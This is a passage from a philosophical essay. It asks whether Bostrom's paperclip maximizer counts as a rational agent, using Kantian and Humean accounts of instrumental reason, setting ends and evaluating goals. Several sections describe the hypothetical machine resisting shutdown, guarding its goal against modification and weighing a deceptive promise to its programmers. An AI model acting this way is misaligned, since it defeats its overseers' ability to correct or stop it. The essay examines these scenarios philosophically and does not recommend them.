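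Kong argues that the standards of instrumental reason come from knowledge of causes and from practical effectiveness. A person who plans well understands what she wants, what would bring it about and what might get in the way. Kant wrote in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that practical propositions about how to produce an object are only applications of theoretical knowledge. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper that also defends Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, likewise treats which means will achieve something as a theoretical question. If this is correct, the maximizer may have all that instrumental reason requires, because it has a goal and an excellent understanding of causes.

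Kong also thinks that Korsgaard's reading weakens morality. G. A. Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone and is in some way committed to taking the means. If his planning already involved moral self-government, it would be hard to explain how morality could oppose it from an independent position. Kong thinks morality can condemn the whole plan because morality has a different source from the planning.

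This is a strong objection to Korsgaard's reading of Kant, but it doesn't solve her puzzle. The woman at the roller coaster knew how to ride it, so her failure, if she failed, was not a mistake about causes. Kong can say that she pursued her end ineffectively only if riding was still her end, and Korsgaard was asking what could make that true.

*Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (Wallace 2001) gives an account of instrumental reason that doesn't require people to approve of their ends. Its examples involve akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. One man decides at midnight to buy a bottle of rum, though he believes he shouldn't. The first shop is closed and the second is out of stock, so he drives on until he finds one that has some. Another man, in a spiteful mood, resolves to burn all his roommate's books, and would fail if he overlooked the cookbooks in the kitchen.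 The two men need not believe there is a good reason for what they are doing to have these ends and pursue them skilfully. Each would still be irrational if he kept his end but refused to take the necessary means.

Wallace concludes that Korsgaard has confused commitment to an end with endorsement of it. The instrumental principle applies to intentions but not to desires, because an intention commits a person to bringing something about. It requires someone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary either to intend the means or to give up the end. The man looking for rum can comply by giving up and going home, so it does not follow that he ought to buy the rum, or even that he has a reason to.

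Wallace explains the force of this requirement by the need for coherent beliefs. He holds that nobody can intend to do something while believing that it is impossible. Suppose a builder intends to put up a plant, believes that she can do so only if she intends to build a road, and has no intention of building one. If she is minimally self-aware, she has three beliefs:

1. It is possible for me to build the plant.
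2. It is possible only if I intend to build a road.
3. I do not intend to build a road.

These beliefs cannot all be true. She can restore coherence by intending to build the road or by giving up on building the plant, and she does not have to ask whether the plant is worth building.

A machine might reason in this way if it had beliefs about its own intentions. Wallace assumes that intentions are normally accessible to consciousness, but a planning program could perhaps keep track of its plans without being conscious. The comparison with people fails because Wallace's characters can all judge what would be best, even though they act against that judgment. In his account, akrasia is a hazardous by-product of the power to choose independently of one's desires, a power that makes rational agency possible. His examples therefore show that people can reason about means without endorsing the end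 on that occasion, but not that a being incapable of endorsing any end could do so.

The maximizer also has fewer ways to comply. Like the builder, it can abandon a plant when the road would mean losing too many paperclips. But it has no standard that would count against its final goal, so it cannot decide that paperclips are not worth a terrible means.

### Whether there is such a principle

The title of *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), by the philosopher Donald Hubin, suggests a shorter answer to Korsgaard. A Humean could say that people ought to take the means to their ends and that nothing further explains why. The principle would then not need to be grounded in norms for adopting ends. But a Kantian can reply that morality needs no foundation either. The problem of violation also remains, because people must be able to fail to follow even a groundless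 principle.

Hubin's earlier work contains a possible example of such a failure. In a 1996 passage quoted in Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2023), Hubin describes someone who values certain ends for their own sake and recognizes the necessary means, but is never motivated to take them. If people can value an end without being motivated to take the means to it, they can violate the principle without having a norm for their ends. Finlay doubts that valuing an end is enough to make the principle apply. He imagines someone who values world peace but believes that achieving it requires slaughtering half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that this person either begin the slaughter or stop valuing peace.

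Finlay himself thinks that reason issues no instrumental command at all. He accepts that a genuine command must be possible to violate, and adds that people must be able to see that it is reasonable. He then improves the wording of the principle until nobody could object to what it demands:

If you intend an end and believe a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to intend that means or stop intending the end.

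Finlay argues that this version is reasonable because nobody can violate it. To intend an end is to intend to act to bring it about, which already includes doing what one believes necessary. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has either overlooked that this one counts or given up the resolution. He may still wish that he could stop without intending to. Likewise, the woman who walks away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

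Korsgaard and Finlay therefore agree that if there is an instrumental norm, there must be other norms of reason. Korsgaard accepts the instrumental norm and infers that there are others, while Finlay rejects the others and infers that there is no instrumental norm.

Finlay's account of the smoker is possible but hard to confirm. Joseph Raz, whom Finlay quotes, holds that guilt and inner conflict can show that someone still has an end he is failing to pursue. Finlay replies that people also feel guilty about ends they merely desire or think they ought to have adopted. Almost any behaviour will fit both descriptions, so examples alone are unlikely to settle which is right. Finlay also admits that people can have intentions they aren't thinking about, and that strong emotion can make them overlook these. He suggests that such lapses are failures of memory, or that the person does not really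 have the intention at that moment.

Finlay still uses the word "ought", but he thinks it always refers to some end, so "you ought to turn on the light" means roughly that turning on the light serves that end. On this account, the maximizer ought to choose site B relative to the end of making paperclips, but it ought to leave the town alone relative to the residents' end of staying alive, and neither end is more rational than the other.

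### The dilemma for the maximizer

If Korsgaard is right, we can understand the maximizer's skill at finding means in two ways, and neither describes a being with only instrumental reason.

The maximizer may conform to the instrumental principle without being guided by it, just as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves as if it were looking for the lowest point. The maximizer is far more complicated than the ball, since it represents its options and predicts their results. But a procedure for comparing numbers would still determine its choice, and it would have no thought that it ought to take the means to its end. In that case, it is a mechanism without rational nature, and the Kantian reply is correct.

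Alternatively, the instrumental principle may guide the maximizer, so that it takes the means because it recognizes that its end requires them, and understands that it could fail to take them. But by Korsgaard's argument, it must then regard paperclips as something it has a reason to pursue, and must have norms for adopting ends. It can use those norms to ask whether paperclips are worth making, so it is not an instrumental optimizer. If Korsgaard is also right to connect the instrumental principle with autonomy, the machine has the rest of practical reason, including the capacity for morality, and a Kantian would have to grant it dignity even if it went on making paperclips.

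A defender of the maximizer could look for a position between the two. Real machines make mistakes, and a well-designed one would check for them. Suppose the maximizer has a written record of its goal and a routine that compares its plans with that record. A fault in the planner makes the machine collect copper wire instead of making paperclips. The routine detects the mismatch and repairs the planner. The machine seems to have violated the instrumental principle and then corrected itself, without using any norm for its ends.

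Korsgaard's puzzle returns when we ask why the copper wire was a mistake. While the fault lasted, the machine pursued copper wire very efficiently. We could say that its end was still paperclips and it was failing, or that its end had changed to copper wire and it was succeeding. The written record alone does not settle this, because it is also part of the machine, and a fault might have altered the record instead of the planner. The engineers can say which part is broken, but only by relying on what they built the machine to do. A thermostat also corrects itself, and we call it faulty when it lets a room get too cold, but that standard comes from the people who want the room warm.

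The dilemma doesn't make Bostrom's thought experiment impossible. A mechanism could be extremely intelligent in his sense and could destroy the town, whether or not its calculations count as reasoning.

### If Korsgaard is wrong

How much of the dilemma survives depends on where her argument fails. If Finlay is right, human beings too lack any contrast between following the instrumental principle and merely conforming to it. People take the means they believe necessary because doing so is part of intending an end, not because reason commands it. Kantians could not then dismiss the maximizer as a mechanism on the ground that it cannot violate the principle, since the residents cannot violate it either. But the maximizer would not gain dignity as a result, because Finlay also denies that pure reason commands anything, and without such commands the residents lose the Kantian basis for their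 own dignity.

If Kong's account of instrumental reason is correct, the maximizer could be a genuine reasoner whose standards are theoretical. It could be wrong about where the iron is or how long a bridge will last, and could correct its beliefs in light of evidence. It would resemble the most rational mortal being in Kant's footnote, whose reason serves other incentives and who has no capacity for respect for the moral law. Those who base dignity on the capacity for morality would still deny that the maximizer has dignity.

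Wallace's account poses the greatest difficulty for a Kantian who wants to use the dilemma. If the instrumental principle requires only commitment and coherent beliefs, it might guide a being that had no norms for its ends. The maximizer would then be rational in Hume's sense and not just a mechanism that imitates a rational being. A Kantian could still argue that it has no dignity, but no longer from the nature of means-ends reasoning. She would have to show directly that the maximizer can neither set its final end nor evaluate it.

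## Setting an end: choosing a goal and being given one

The Kantian reply depends partly on the claim that the maximizer cannot set ends, which means adopting goals by its own choice. The maximizer works towards making paperclips, but a Kantian will ask how it came to have that goal and whether it contributed anything except calculation.

### Why nobody can force an end on someone else

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, Kant defined an end as an object that a rational being chooses, and whose idea leads that being to act to produce it (6:381). If the idea of a table leads a carpenter to cut wood to make it, the table is her end.

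Kant added that other people can force me to act but cannot force me to have an end. A guard can make a prisoner dig a trench. The trench is still the guard's end, and the prisoner digs in order to avoid a beating, which is an end of his own. A few pages later (6:384–385), Kant drew a general conclusion:

1. Every action has an end.
2. Nobody can have an end without making it their end themselves.
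3. So having any end at all is an act of freedom and not an effect of nature.

The example of the guard does not prove the second step. Threats work on someone who already has ends, but the maximizer's programmers wrote a goal into a machine that had none. Kant would have to reply that they produced only a drive towards paperclips, and that a drive becomes an end when a free being adopts it. On that view, the second step is close to a definition, and if the maximizer is not free, it has no ends at all, despite its planning.

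Kant used the same idea to explain why I cannot have a duty to make another person perfect. That person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own notion of duty, and nobody else can do this for him (6:386). By the same reasoning, a programmer could not set an end for a machine. At best, she could build a machine that could set its own.

### Taking up an incentive

In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (6:23–24), Kant wrote that no incentive can move a free person to act unless the person has "incorporated it into his maxim". A maxim is a rule that someone makes for their own conduct. An incentive is roughly a feature that makes something attractive, such as the sweetness of a pear. Favaretto (2023) explains in *What Is It to Incorporate an Incentive into a Maxim?* that Henry Allison named this claim the Incorporation Thesis, and that it rules out the view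 that desires compete and the strongest determines the choice.

Suppose a tired nurse wants to go home before her shift ends. On the strongest-desire view, she leaves if the wish is strong enough. On Kant's view, she leaves only if she lets the wish count as a reason, by adopting a rule such as "I go home when I am tired". Tamar Schapiro, whom Favaretto quotes, points out that on Kant's view the nurse not only can decide whether to act on her wish but must, because the wish cannot lead to action without her decision.

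Grenberg (2001), in *Feeling, Desire and Interest in Kant's Theory of Action*, credits Allison with showing that actions based on desire can be free in Kant's theory. If only moral actions were free, someone who took up gardening because she liked flowers would not have set an end.

Favaretto argues that to incorporate an incentive is to take an interest in something because of it. Kant defined an interest as an incentive that reason represents, and he thought creatures without reason feel only impulses. On Favaretto's reading, a person can take an interest without stepping back to examine her desire. She can eat a pear for its sweetness without deliberating, as long as she treats the sweetness as a reason to eat it.

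This requirement is modest, but the maximizer does not meet it merely by assigning a high number to paperclips, because the number alone does not represent them as desirable. A programmer could turn the maximizer into a paperclip minimizer by putting a minus sign in front of its utility function. Both machines would count paperclips in the same way, but the count would affect their behaviour differently. The prospect of more paperclips reliably moves the maximizer, which may be enough to give it something like an incentive, but does not show that it treats that prospect as a reason.

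Not everyone accepts Allison's reading. Favaretto reports that Patrick Frierson limits the thesis to desires that involve the understanding, and thinks people sometimes act directly on instinct. McCarty (2008), in *Kant's Incorporation Requirement*, calls Kant's sentence obscure. He argues that the choice it describes belongs to what Kant called the noumenal world, which people cannot experience, but appears in experience as a person's whole character. If McCarty is right, Kant was not describing a step before each action, and nobody could test a machine by looking for that step in its workings. The Kantian reply can more easily accommodate Frierson's view, because a being that sometimes acts on instinct can still have the capacity to do otherwise.

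### Reath: evaluation and commitment

Kant said little about what happens when someone adopts an end that morality does not require. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, proposes a Kantian account of this but does not claim that Kant held it. He considers final ends that are up to the person, such as learning to bake bread, walking a pilgrim route or having children. People often "fall into" such ends rather than choosing them at a particular moment, as when someone plays the piano now and then and gradually finds that it matters to her. Reath counts this as setting an end if she then endorses the end.

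Reath divides setting an end into two parts, which he calls moments, though they need not happen at different times. In the evaluative moment, a person assesses the reasons for adopting an end. She starts from her interests, because the features of an activity that attract her seem to her to be reasons for doing it. She then considers whether they are good reasons. Reath thinks practical reason contributes procedures for this assessment rather than a list of worthwhile ends. For example, she should ask whether she will still be satisfied with her choice years later.

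Evaluation rarely settles which end to choose. The piano and Italian may both be worth learning, but she may have time for only one. When she commits to one, she makes it her end, and Reath holds that this gives her a new reason to pursue it, beyond the reasons that made it worth choosing. He compares this to a law. Drivers may have good reasons to get their cars inspected every year, but once a legislature requires it, they have a further reason that does not depend on whether inspections are useful. The law also rules out some excuses, such as the cost.

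A commitment to the piano works similarly. While learning the piano is still the pianist's end, not feeling like practising tonight isn't a sufficient reason to skip it. If she has stopped enjoying music altogether, she has a reason to give up the end, and once she does, it no longer requires her to practise. More important ends and obligations can also take priority. Reath thinks that by giving herself reasons of this kind, a person becomes a centre of guidance over and above her various motives.

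One objection is that people cannot make a pointless activity worth doing just by deciding to do it. Reath answers that a reason of commitment adds nothing to the merits of the end. It is closer to a consistency requirement that one either act on the end or abandon it. This makes his claim more plausible, but it also makes commitment similar to the instrumental requirement, which Wallace explained without appealing to the worth of ends.

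Reath's account of setting an end is narrower than Kant's. In Wallace's example, a man drives around at midnight looking for rum, although he believes he shouldn't buy any. For Kant, the man has an end, so he must have freely made it his end. On Reath's account, he has not set it through reason, because his commitment goes against his evaluation.

### Testing the maximizer

Some writers on AI use a much less demanding idea of agency. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, defines agents as goal-oriented in the sense that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It makes no claim that they want anything. If we extend this idea to ends, we get a thin account on which any goal-directed choice counts as setting one. The three accounts can be compared on four things that the maximizer does:

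| What the maximizer does | Does it set an end on Kant's account? | On Reath's? | On the thin account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a subgoal, such as building a factory | No | No | Yes |
| Ranks outcomes | No | No, though this resembles evaluation | Not until it acts on the ranking |
| Pursues the goal its programmers gave it | No | No, because it never endorses the goal | Yes |
| Keeps to a plan | No | No, though this resembles commitment | Yes |

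The answers in Kant's column all assume that the machine is not free. Without that assumption, the factory would be a good candidate for an end, because the machine has an idea of the factory and acts on that idea to produce it, just as the carpenter does with her table. But the carpenter can give up both the table and whatever she wanted it for, while the maximizer can only exchange the factory for a better way of making paperclips. Reath would say that a person's reasons to take the means come from her commitment to the end. If the maximizer has made no commitment to paperclips in his sense, it has no reason of this kind to build the factory.

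The same difficulty arises when the maximizer makes keeping its agreements a final goal to get cheaper iron. It has considered what it would gain by adopting the goal, but not whether keeping agreements is worth doing for its own sake. A person would be in a similar position if she took a pill that made her love chess because a rich uncle had offered to pay her for loving it. She would not have set chess as an end through reason, in Reath's sense, unless she later found something in the game to endorse.

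Ranking outcomes is not the same as setting an end, even when human beings do it. Someone can rank twenty holidays from best to worst without deciding to take any of them. The maximizer's ranking compares possibilities and affects what the machine does next, but it is not Reath's evaluative moment. Reath distinguishes assessing an end from finding out how strongly one prefers it, and the maximizer's comparison never includes a judgment about whether to want paperclips.

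On Reath's account, the maximizer would have to endorse the goal it started with as worth having in order to set it as an end, and it never does. Its best defence is that people fall into ends too. A baker's daughter may have made bread since childhood without ever choosing to, and if she endorses baking as an adult, she has set it as her end. But when she reviews that end, she can find reasons to stop, such as boredom or a talent for something else. The maximizer could review its paperclip goal too, but as Bostrom explained, it would judge even a change of goal by the number of paperclips.

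The maximizer comes closest to Reath's account when it keeps to a plan. Suppose it has half built a plant that will yield 1,000,000 paperclips, and then discovers a site that would yield 1,030,000. If moving would reduce its total by 40,000, it stays. If the new site would yield 1,050,000, it moves. It persists only because it has calculated that persisting yields more paperclips. But calculations take time, and the machine might do better with a rule against reopening any plan for a month. For that month, the rule would exclude some considerations whatever their merits, much as the pianist's commitment excludes her mood. The machine would then have part of what Reath means by commitment, but this commitment would apply only to plans and would not follow from any judgment that the final goal was worth pursuing.

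Kant described a man who pursues a pleasure he has decided on, whatever sacrifice it takes, but gives it up at once when he sees that it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant thought this showed freedom in the highest degree. The maximizer could be as persistent as this man, but it could not give up its plan for his reason, because neglecting someone matters to it only if it affects the number of paperclips.

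### Whether nature gives people their ends

If the maximizer has set no end because programmers supplied its goal, human beings may have set none either, because evolution and upbringing supplied their desires. Kant seems to concede much of this. He wrote that the impulses of their nature give everyone their own happiness as an end, and that people inevitably will it (6:386). This is hard to reconcile with his claim, shortly before, that having any end is an act of freedom.

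Kantians reply that a desire presents a possible end but does not set it. Hunger makes a loaf of bread look worth eating, but a hungry person may eat it, save it for her guests or give it away, and her end depends on which she chooses. Something similar may be true of happiness. Kant described it as lasting satisfaction with one's condition and left people to decide what belongs to their own happiness. On this reading, nature makes everyone want to be satisfied, but each person still has to decide whether to seek satisfaction in farming or in music.

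This reading does not remove the conflict completely, since people cannot choose whether to want happiness in general. A Kantian may have to admit that nobody sets happiness as an end, and claim only that people freely choose their more particular ends. That is less than Kant claimed, but it still distinguishes people from the maximizer, which can choose only the means to its final goal.

A Humean will answer that the hungry person gives the bread away only because another desire, such as pity or a wish for approval, was stronger. The apparent decision about a desire is then a contest between desires. Reath objects that some desires carry no weight as reasons, as common sense accepts. A man on a high balcony may feel a sudden urge to throw his keys over the edge without thinking that the urge gives him any reason to do it. If only desires that survive reflection count as reasons, then reflection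 gives them their authority. But the Humean can still explain that reflection by further desires, such as a desire not to look foolish.

The Kantian needs to claim that people can decide which of their desires count, not just that people have many desires while the maximizer has one goal. A programmer could give a machine twenty goals and let the one with the highest score win. The machine's goals would conflict, but it would still only compare their scores.

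Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, criticizes Korsgaard's account of value for blurring Kant's distinction between moral and non-moral goodness. According to Reath, Timmermann also thinks that for Kant, inclination fixes people's non-moral ends and reason only finds the means to them. On this reading, people set these ends freely only in that they can reject any of them on moral grounds. A woman who collects stamps because she likes them is then very like the maximizer in her collecting, except that she would be free to stop if she learned that the stamps were stolen.

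If Timmermann is right, the maximizer lacks dignity because it cannot refuse an end on moral grounds, not because it cannot choose its ends as people choose their hobbies. Programmers could not give it this power simply by adding a ban on clearing inhabited towns. The machine would follow the ban because its program required it to, just as it pursues paperclips.

Reath doubts Timmermann's reading. He cites the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, where Kant wrote of freeing the will from "the despotism of desires", which makes people incapable of choosing for themselves. Kant connected this freedom with an aptitude for ends in general, so he seems to have had more than moral ends in mind. The passage favours Reath, though it comes from a discussion of culture and Kant says little there about how reason helps people choose. A defender of the Kantian reply does not need to settle whether people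 choose their non-moral ends or can only veto them, because an instrumental optimizer can do neither.

### Kantians on whether machines can set ends

Several Kantians have asked the same question about real AI systems, which are much less single-minded than the maximizer. Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that such systems follow hypothetical imperatives written by their programmers. They say the programmers choose rules that will please the users, so the users' happiness determines the machine's "will" from outside. This does not describe the maximizer, which pleases nobody. But their more general claim, that these systems have no choice but to do what their programming requires, does apply to it.

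Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, doubts that AI machines should even be called heteronomous. On some readings of Kant, heteronomy still involves a choice, because a person who follows a hypothetical imperative does so freely. AI machines do not seem to make this choice. Franz suggests that they are heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as tools of beings that set ends. If he is right, the maximizer is heteronomous only by analogy, because it has no will that could have given itself a different law.

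Describing AI machines as tools works best when somebody is using them. The maximizer's programmers may have wanted a few boxes of paperclips, but they certainly did not want it to use up the earth. Once it resists their attempts to switch it off, it serves no one's end. Franz could say that it is still a tool because it was made as one, like an unattended chainsaw. That would explain why the maximizer has not set an end, but not whose end it is pursuing.

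Sanwoolu argues that AI systems can be aligned with Kantian principles without being moral agents in Kant's sense. Such alignment would make them safer to live with, but their good conduct would not show that they had set their own ends. If programmers made a maximizer check every plan against the categorical imperative, it would still have only the goals and limits they gave it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, are more optimistic about what designers might achieve. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is a being with two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of the good. Rawls took the second to include forming and revising a view of what is worth pursuing, as well as acting on it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel. They do not think current AI agents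 have these capacities, or that they will appear on their own as systems improve, but they think designers might be able to build them in deliberately.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". Today's agents can select actions, adjust their plans and pursue goals without constant human guidance. They call this self-direction and do not claim it amounts to autonomy in any deeper philosophical sense. The maximizer has self-direction to an extraordinary degree. It would also satisfy their requirement that a person persist over time, since it could keep working for centuries. But it fails the test for a conception of the good because it can revise its view of what is worth pursuing only in ways that serve the view it already has.

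On their account, being made by engineers does not prevent a machine from being a person. Manna and Nath also need more than the machine's origin to support their argument, since parents and teachers shape what people come to want too. The deciding factor is whether the engineers gave the machine a fixed goal or the ability to decide which goals to adopt. A paperclip maximizer has a fixed goal by definition, but a different machine built from similar parts might be able to set ends.

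## Evaluating an end: by what standard a goal can be judged

A machine that could decide which goals to adopt would need some way of evaluating them. An agent evaluates its goal only if it judges the goal by a standard other than the goal itself. Evaluating a goal is easy to confuse with changing it or endorsing it. An agent changes its goal when it stops pursuing one final end and takes up another, whatever the cause. It endorses its goal when it is in favour of having it.

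In people, judging a goal, giving it up and having feelings about having it often happen together. A woman who quits gambling has usually decided that it was ruining her life, and she is glad to be rid of it. But a brain injury could end her interest in gambling without any decision on her part. She could also be happy to be a gambler without ever asking whether she should be one, or conclude that gambling is worthless and keep doing it.

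### Keeping a goal and selling it

Suppose engineers propose to make the maximizer pursue staples instead of paperclips. The machine compares how many paperclips it can expect in each case:

Keep the goal: 1,000,000 paperclips

Switch to staples: 1,000 paperclips

A paperclip maximizer resists a change to its goal. Then a staple company offers to make 2,000,000 paperclips if the machine will switch goals. If the machine trusts the company completely, it accepts. If a broken promise would leave it with only 1,000 paperclips, it accepts as long as it thinks the company has a better than 50 per cent chance of delivering.

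Both times the machine applies the test Bostrom described, which Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) word as "which goal leads to the greatest number of paperclips?" in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. The machine keeps its goal in one case and gives it up in the other, but in neither does it judge whether paperclips are worth making. It does judge the staple goal by something other than staples, but only as a means of getting paperclips, as it would judge a new furnace.

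Other goals produce the same pattern. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might take money to start promoting a company's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to save the rest.

People also protect their goals. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a pacifist called Gandhi who could take a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would presumably refuse, because he would probably kill someone if he took it. His refusal has the same form as the maximizer's, so protecting a goal does not show that an agent can't evaluate it. But a pacifist can also ask whether pacifism is right, for example when an army invades his country, and he might decide that it isn't.

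Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip maximizer seems to undergo a moral education. When it reaches human intelligence, it realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goal, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, what the programmers want and the flourishing of humanity. By the time it can turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It even searches its code for a hidden switch that its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal, and briefly considers destroying itself in case there is one.

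In this story, the machine makes each change because its goal at the time favours doing so, and it then protects the new mixture as firmly as it protected the old goal. It never concludes that people matter more than paperclips. Miller and colleagues also imagine a person pleading with a pure paperclip maximizer for their life. If the machine had made a mathematical error, the person could point it out and might survive. Otherwise, the only argument that could work is that sparing them would lead to more paperclips.

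### Being unsure which goal matters

An agent that is unsure of its goal looks more like an evaluator. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that paperclips are what matters and a 0.4 probability that staples are, and it has enough wire for 100 paperclips or 180 staples. It needs a common scale to compare these options, so assume a paperclip is worth as much if paperclips matter as a staple is if staples matter.

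Paperclips: 0.6 × 100 = 60

Staples: 0.4 × 180 = 72

The agent makes staples, although it thinks paperclips are more likely to matter. If it raised the probability for paperclips to 0.7, the totals would be 70 and 54, and it would make paperclips. The choice of scale is just as important, and the formula doesn't determine it. If a staple were worth only half as much as a paperclip, the original total for staples would be 36.

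Whether this agent evaluates its goals depends on what the probabilities are about. Suppose its engineers have written either "paperclips" or "staples" on a card, sealed it in an envelope, and built the machine to make whatever the card names. The machine is then uncertain about what the card says, but its final goal is fixed. Miller and colleagues mention a similar system, whose utility function favors one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Learning the answer changes the system's behavior but not its utility function.

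Alternatively, 0.6 might be the agent's confidence that paperclips are really worth making. The agent then has an idea of worth that is separate from both goals, and it can be wrong about which goal is worth pursuing. It evaluates the goals before the multiplication, when it considers the arguments that lead it to 0.6 instead of 0.3. If programmers typed in the 0.6 and no argument could change it, the agent would behave exactly like an ordinary maximizer whose utility function gave 0.6 points for each paperclip and 0.4 for each staple.

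An agent can follow a fixed rule and still evaluate things, as an examiner does when she marks essays by a fixed scheme. But she does not evaluate the scheme by applying it, and an agent that always does what has the highest expected worth does not thereby evaluate that rule.

Gary Watson's essay *Free Agency*, in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson 1982), uses the same kind of arithmetic to contrast two views of reason. On Hume's view, reason works out probabilities and expected values but has no part in assigning the initial values. On Plato's view, reason also decides what has value and how much. A Humean would say that the uncertain agent is reasoning when it multiplies, but a Kantian, like Plato, would also require it to have reasoned about the values it multiplies.

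### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson reprints, is about what people want to want. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. Not every desire about a desire is a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand it, without wanting the craving to make him take the drug.

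Frankfurt thinks a being must have second-order volitions to be a person. He calls an agent that has desires without them a wanton, a category in which he includes animals and very young children. A wanton can still be highly rational. It can work out how to get what it wants and can wait for it, but it does not care which of its desires moves it.

Frankfurt illustrates this with addicts who all give in to the same craving. An unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. A wanton addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. A willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore his craving if it began to fade.

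A maximizer that never considered its own goal would be a rational wanton. The machine that refuses to switch to staples is more like the willing addict, because it wants the paperclip goal to keep governing what it does and would restore that goal if it weakened. On a literal reading of Frankfurt's definition, this machine has a second-order volition and so is not a wanton. The definition is easy to meet, since Frankfurt says in a note that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. If a machine's goals count as desires, the maximizer might be a person in his sense.

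However, the machine's preference for its goal is itself a result of the goal. It wants to keep wanting paperclips because this will lead to more paperclips, and it will sell the desire to the staple company for the same reason. The unwilling addict's preference for abstaining can count against his craving because it does not come from the craving. The maximizer has no preference that could count against paperclips in this way. Although it endorses its goal, it does not evaluate it any more than a wanton would.

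Watson objects that a person could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. They are still only desires, and bringing them into a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them more authority. Frankfurt had anticipated the problem, saying that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, this commitment "resounds" through every higher order, so no further question arises. Watson answers that the explanation then rests entirely on the decisive commitment, and the orders of desire add very little to it.

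The maximizer illustrates Watson's point. It wants paperclips, wants to want them, and wants to want to want them, since losing any of these attitudes would probably mean fewer paperclips. It endorses its goal at every order of desire, but it has never asked whether paperclips are worth making.

### Valuing and wanting

Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face even though he sees no value at all in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that he would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good life that he could defend. He acts unfreely when something else moves him to act against those values.

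In Watson's account, God and animals are both free of this conflict because each has only one source of motivation. God's is his judgement of what is good, and an animal's is appetite. The maximizer also has only one source, but its behaviour would not show whether that source is judgement or appetite. A machine that judged paperclips supremely good would build the same factories as one with an enormous appetite for them. Watson admits that the difference between valuing and wanting is hard to draw in terms of behaviour.

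Animals are still the better comparison for an instrumental optimizer. Someone who judges an end good can be mistaken and can look for reasons for and against that judgment, but the maximizer has no way to ask whether it is wrong to assign paperclips a high number.

Charles Taylor makes a related distinction in *Responsibility for Self*, another essay in the anthology. A "simple weigher" gives up something he wants only because it gets in the way of something he wants more, as when he puts off lunch so that he can swim first. A "strong evaluator" can reject a desire because it is cowardly or degrading, even if it would not prevent him from getting anything else he wants. In Taylor's example, a man who struggles with overeating may see this as a matter of dignity, as a strong evaluator would, or somebody may persuade him that it is only about his cholesterol and lifetime enjoyment. The maximizer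 is a simple weigher with only one thing to weigh. It can learn the word "cowardly" and predict when people will use it, but it would never give up a plan because the plan was cowardly.

### The regress of standards

All these accounts of evaluation face the same difficulty. Suppose the gambler quits because gambling makes her an unreliable mother. She has judged gambling by how it affects her children. If asked why that matters so much, she may answer that her children depend on her, but then she can be asked why she should care about that. Her answers must go on forever, go in a circle, or end with a standard that she has not judged by any other.

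If they end with an unjudged standard, a defender of the maximizer can say that she is in the same position as the machine. Both take a standard for granted and judge other things by it, gambling in her case and factories in the machine's. Her standard may be kinder and more complicated, but the Kantian reply needs a difference in their capacity to evaluate ends.

One response is that the answers end with a choice for which there are no reasons. Taylor argues against this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. Sartre thought no principle could settle this and the man simply had to choose. Taylor replies that the man faces a terrible dilemma only because both claims already matter to him. If his choices created the claims, he could escape the dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer counted,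 and he could also make a terrible dilemma out of whether to buy an ice cream.

Taylor thinks a goal can be judged without a final, fully stated standard. When people question their most basic values, they rely on a vague sense of what is important and try to put it into words. Doing so partly changes that sense, but some attempts are still more truthful than others. A person who decides every question by calculating total happiness has avoided asking whether to decide that way. Taylor gives no clear test for when someone has got the words right, but his account does identify a difference between people and the maximizer. The maximizer's utility function already specifies exactly what it pursues, and the maximizer has no vaguer sense of importance with which to question that function.

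A puzzle about logic by Lewis Carroll suggests another way to stop the regress. Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, infers that the match is off. If she first had to add the premise that this inference is valid, she would need another premise to use that one, and she would never reach the conclusion. *Constructivism and particularism* concludes that recognizing a rule of inference as valid is different from reasoning with it. Likewise, someone might use a standard to judge her ends without treating it as another claim she has to judge first.

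This shows how evaluation could stop without being arbitrary, but it does not yet distinguish the gambler from the maximizer, which also follows a procedure without first proving it valid. A Kantian has to explain why some procedures can test an end while "count the paperclips" only assumes one. Humeans and realists about value have their own answers, which are easiest to compare in the case of an agent with only one concern.

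### The Kantian answer: constraints on deliberation

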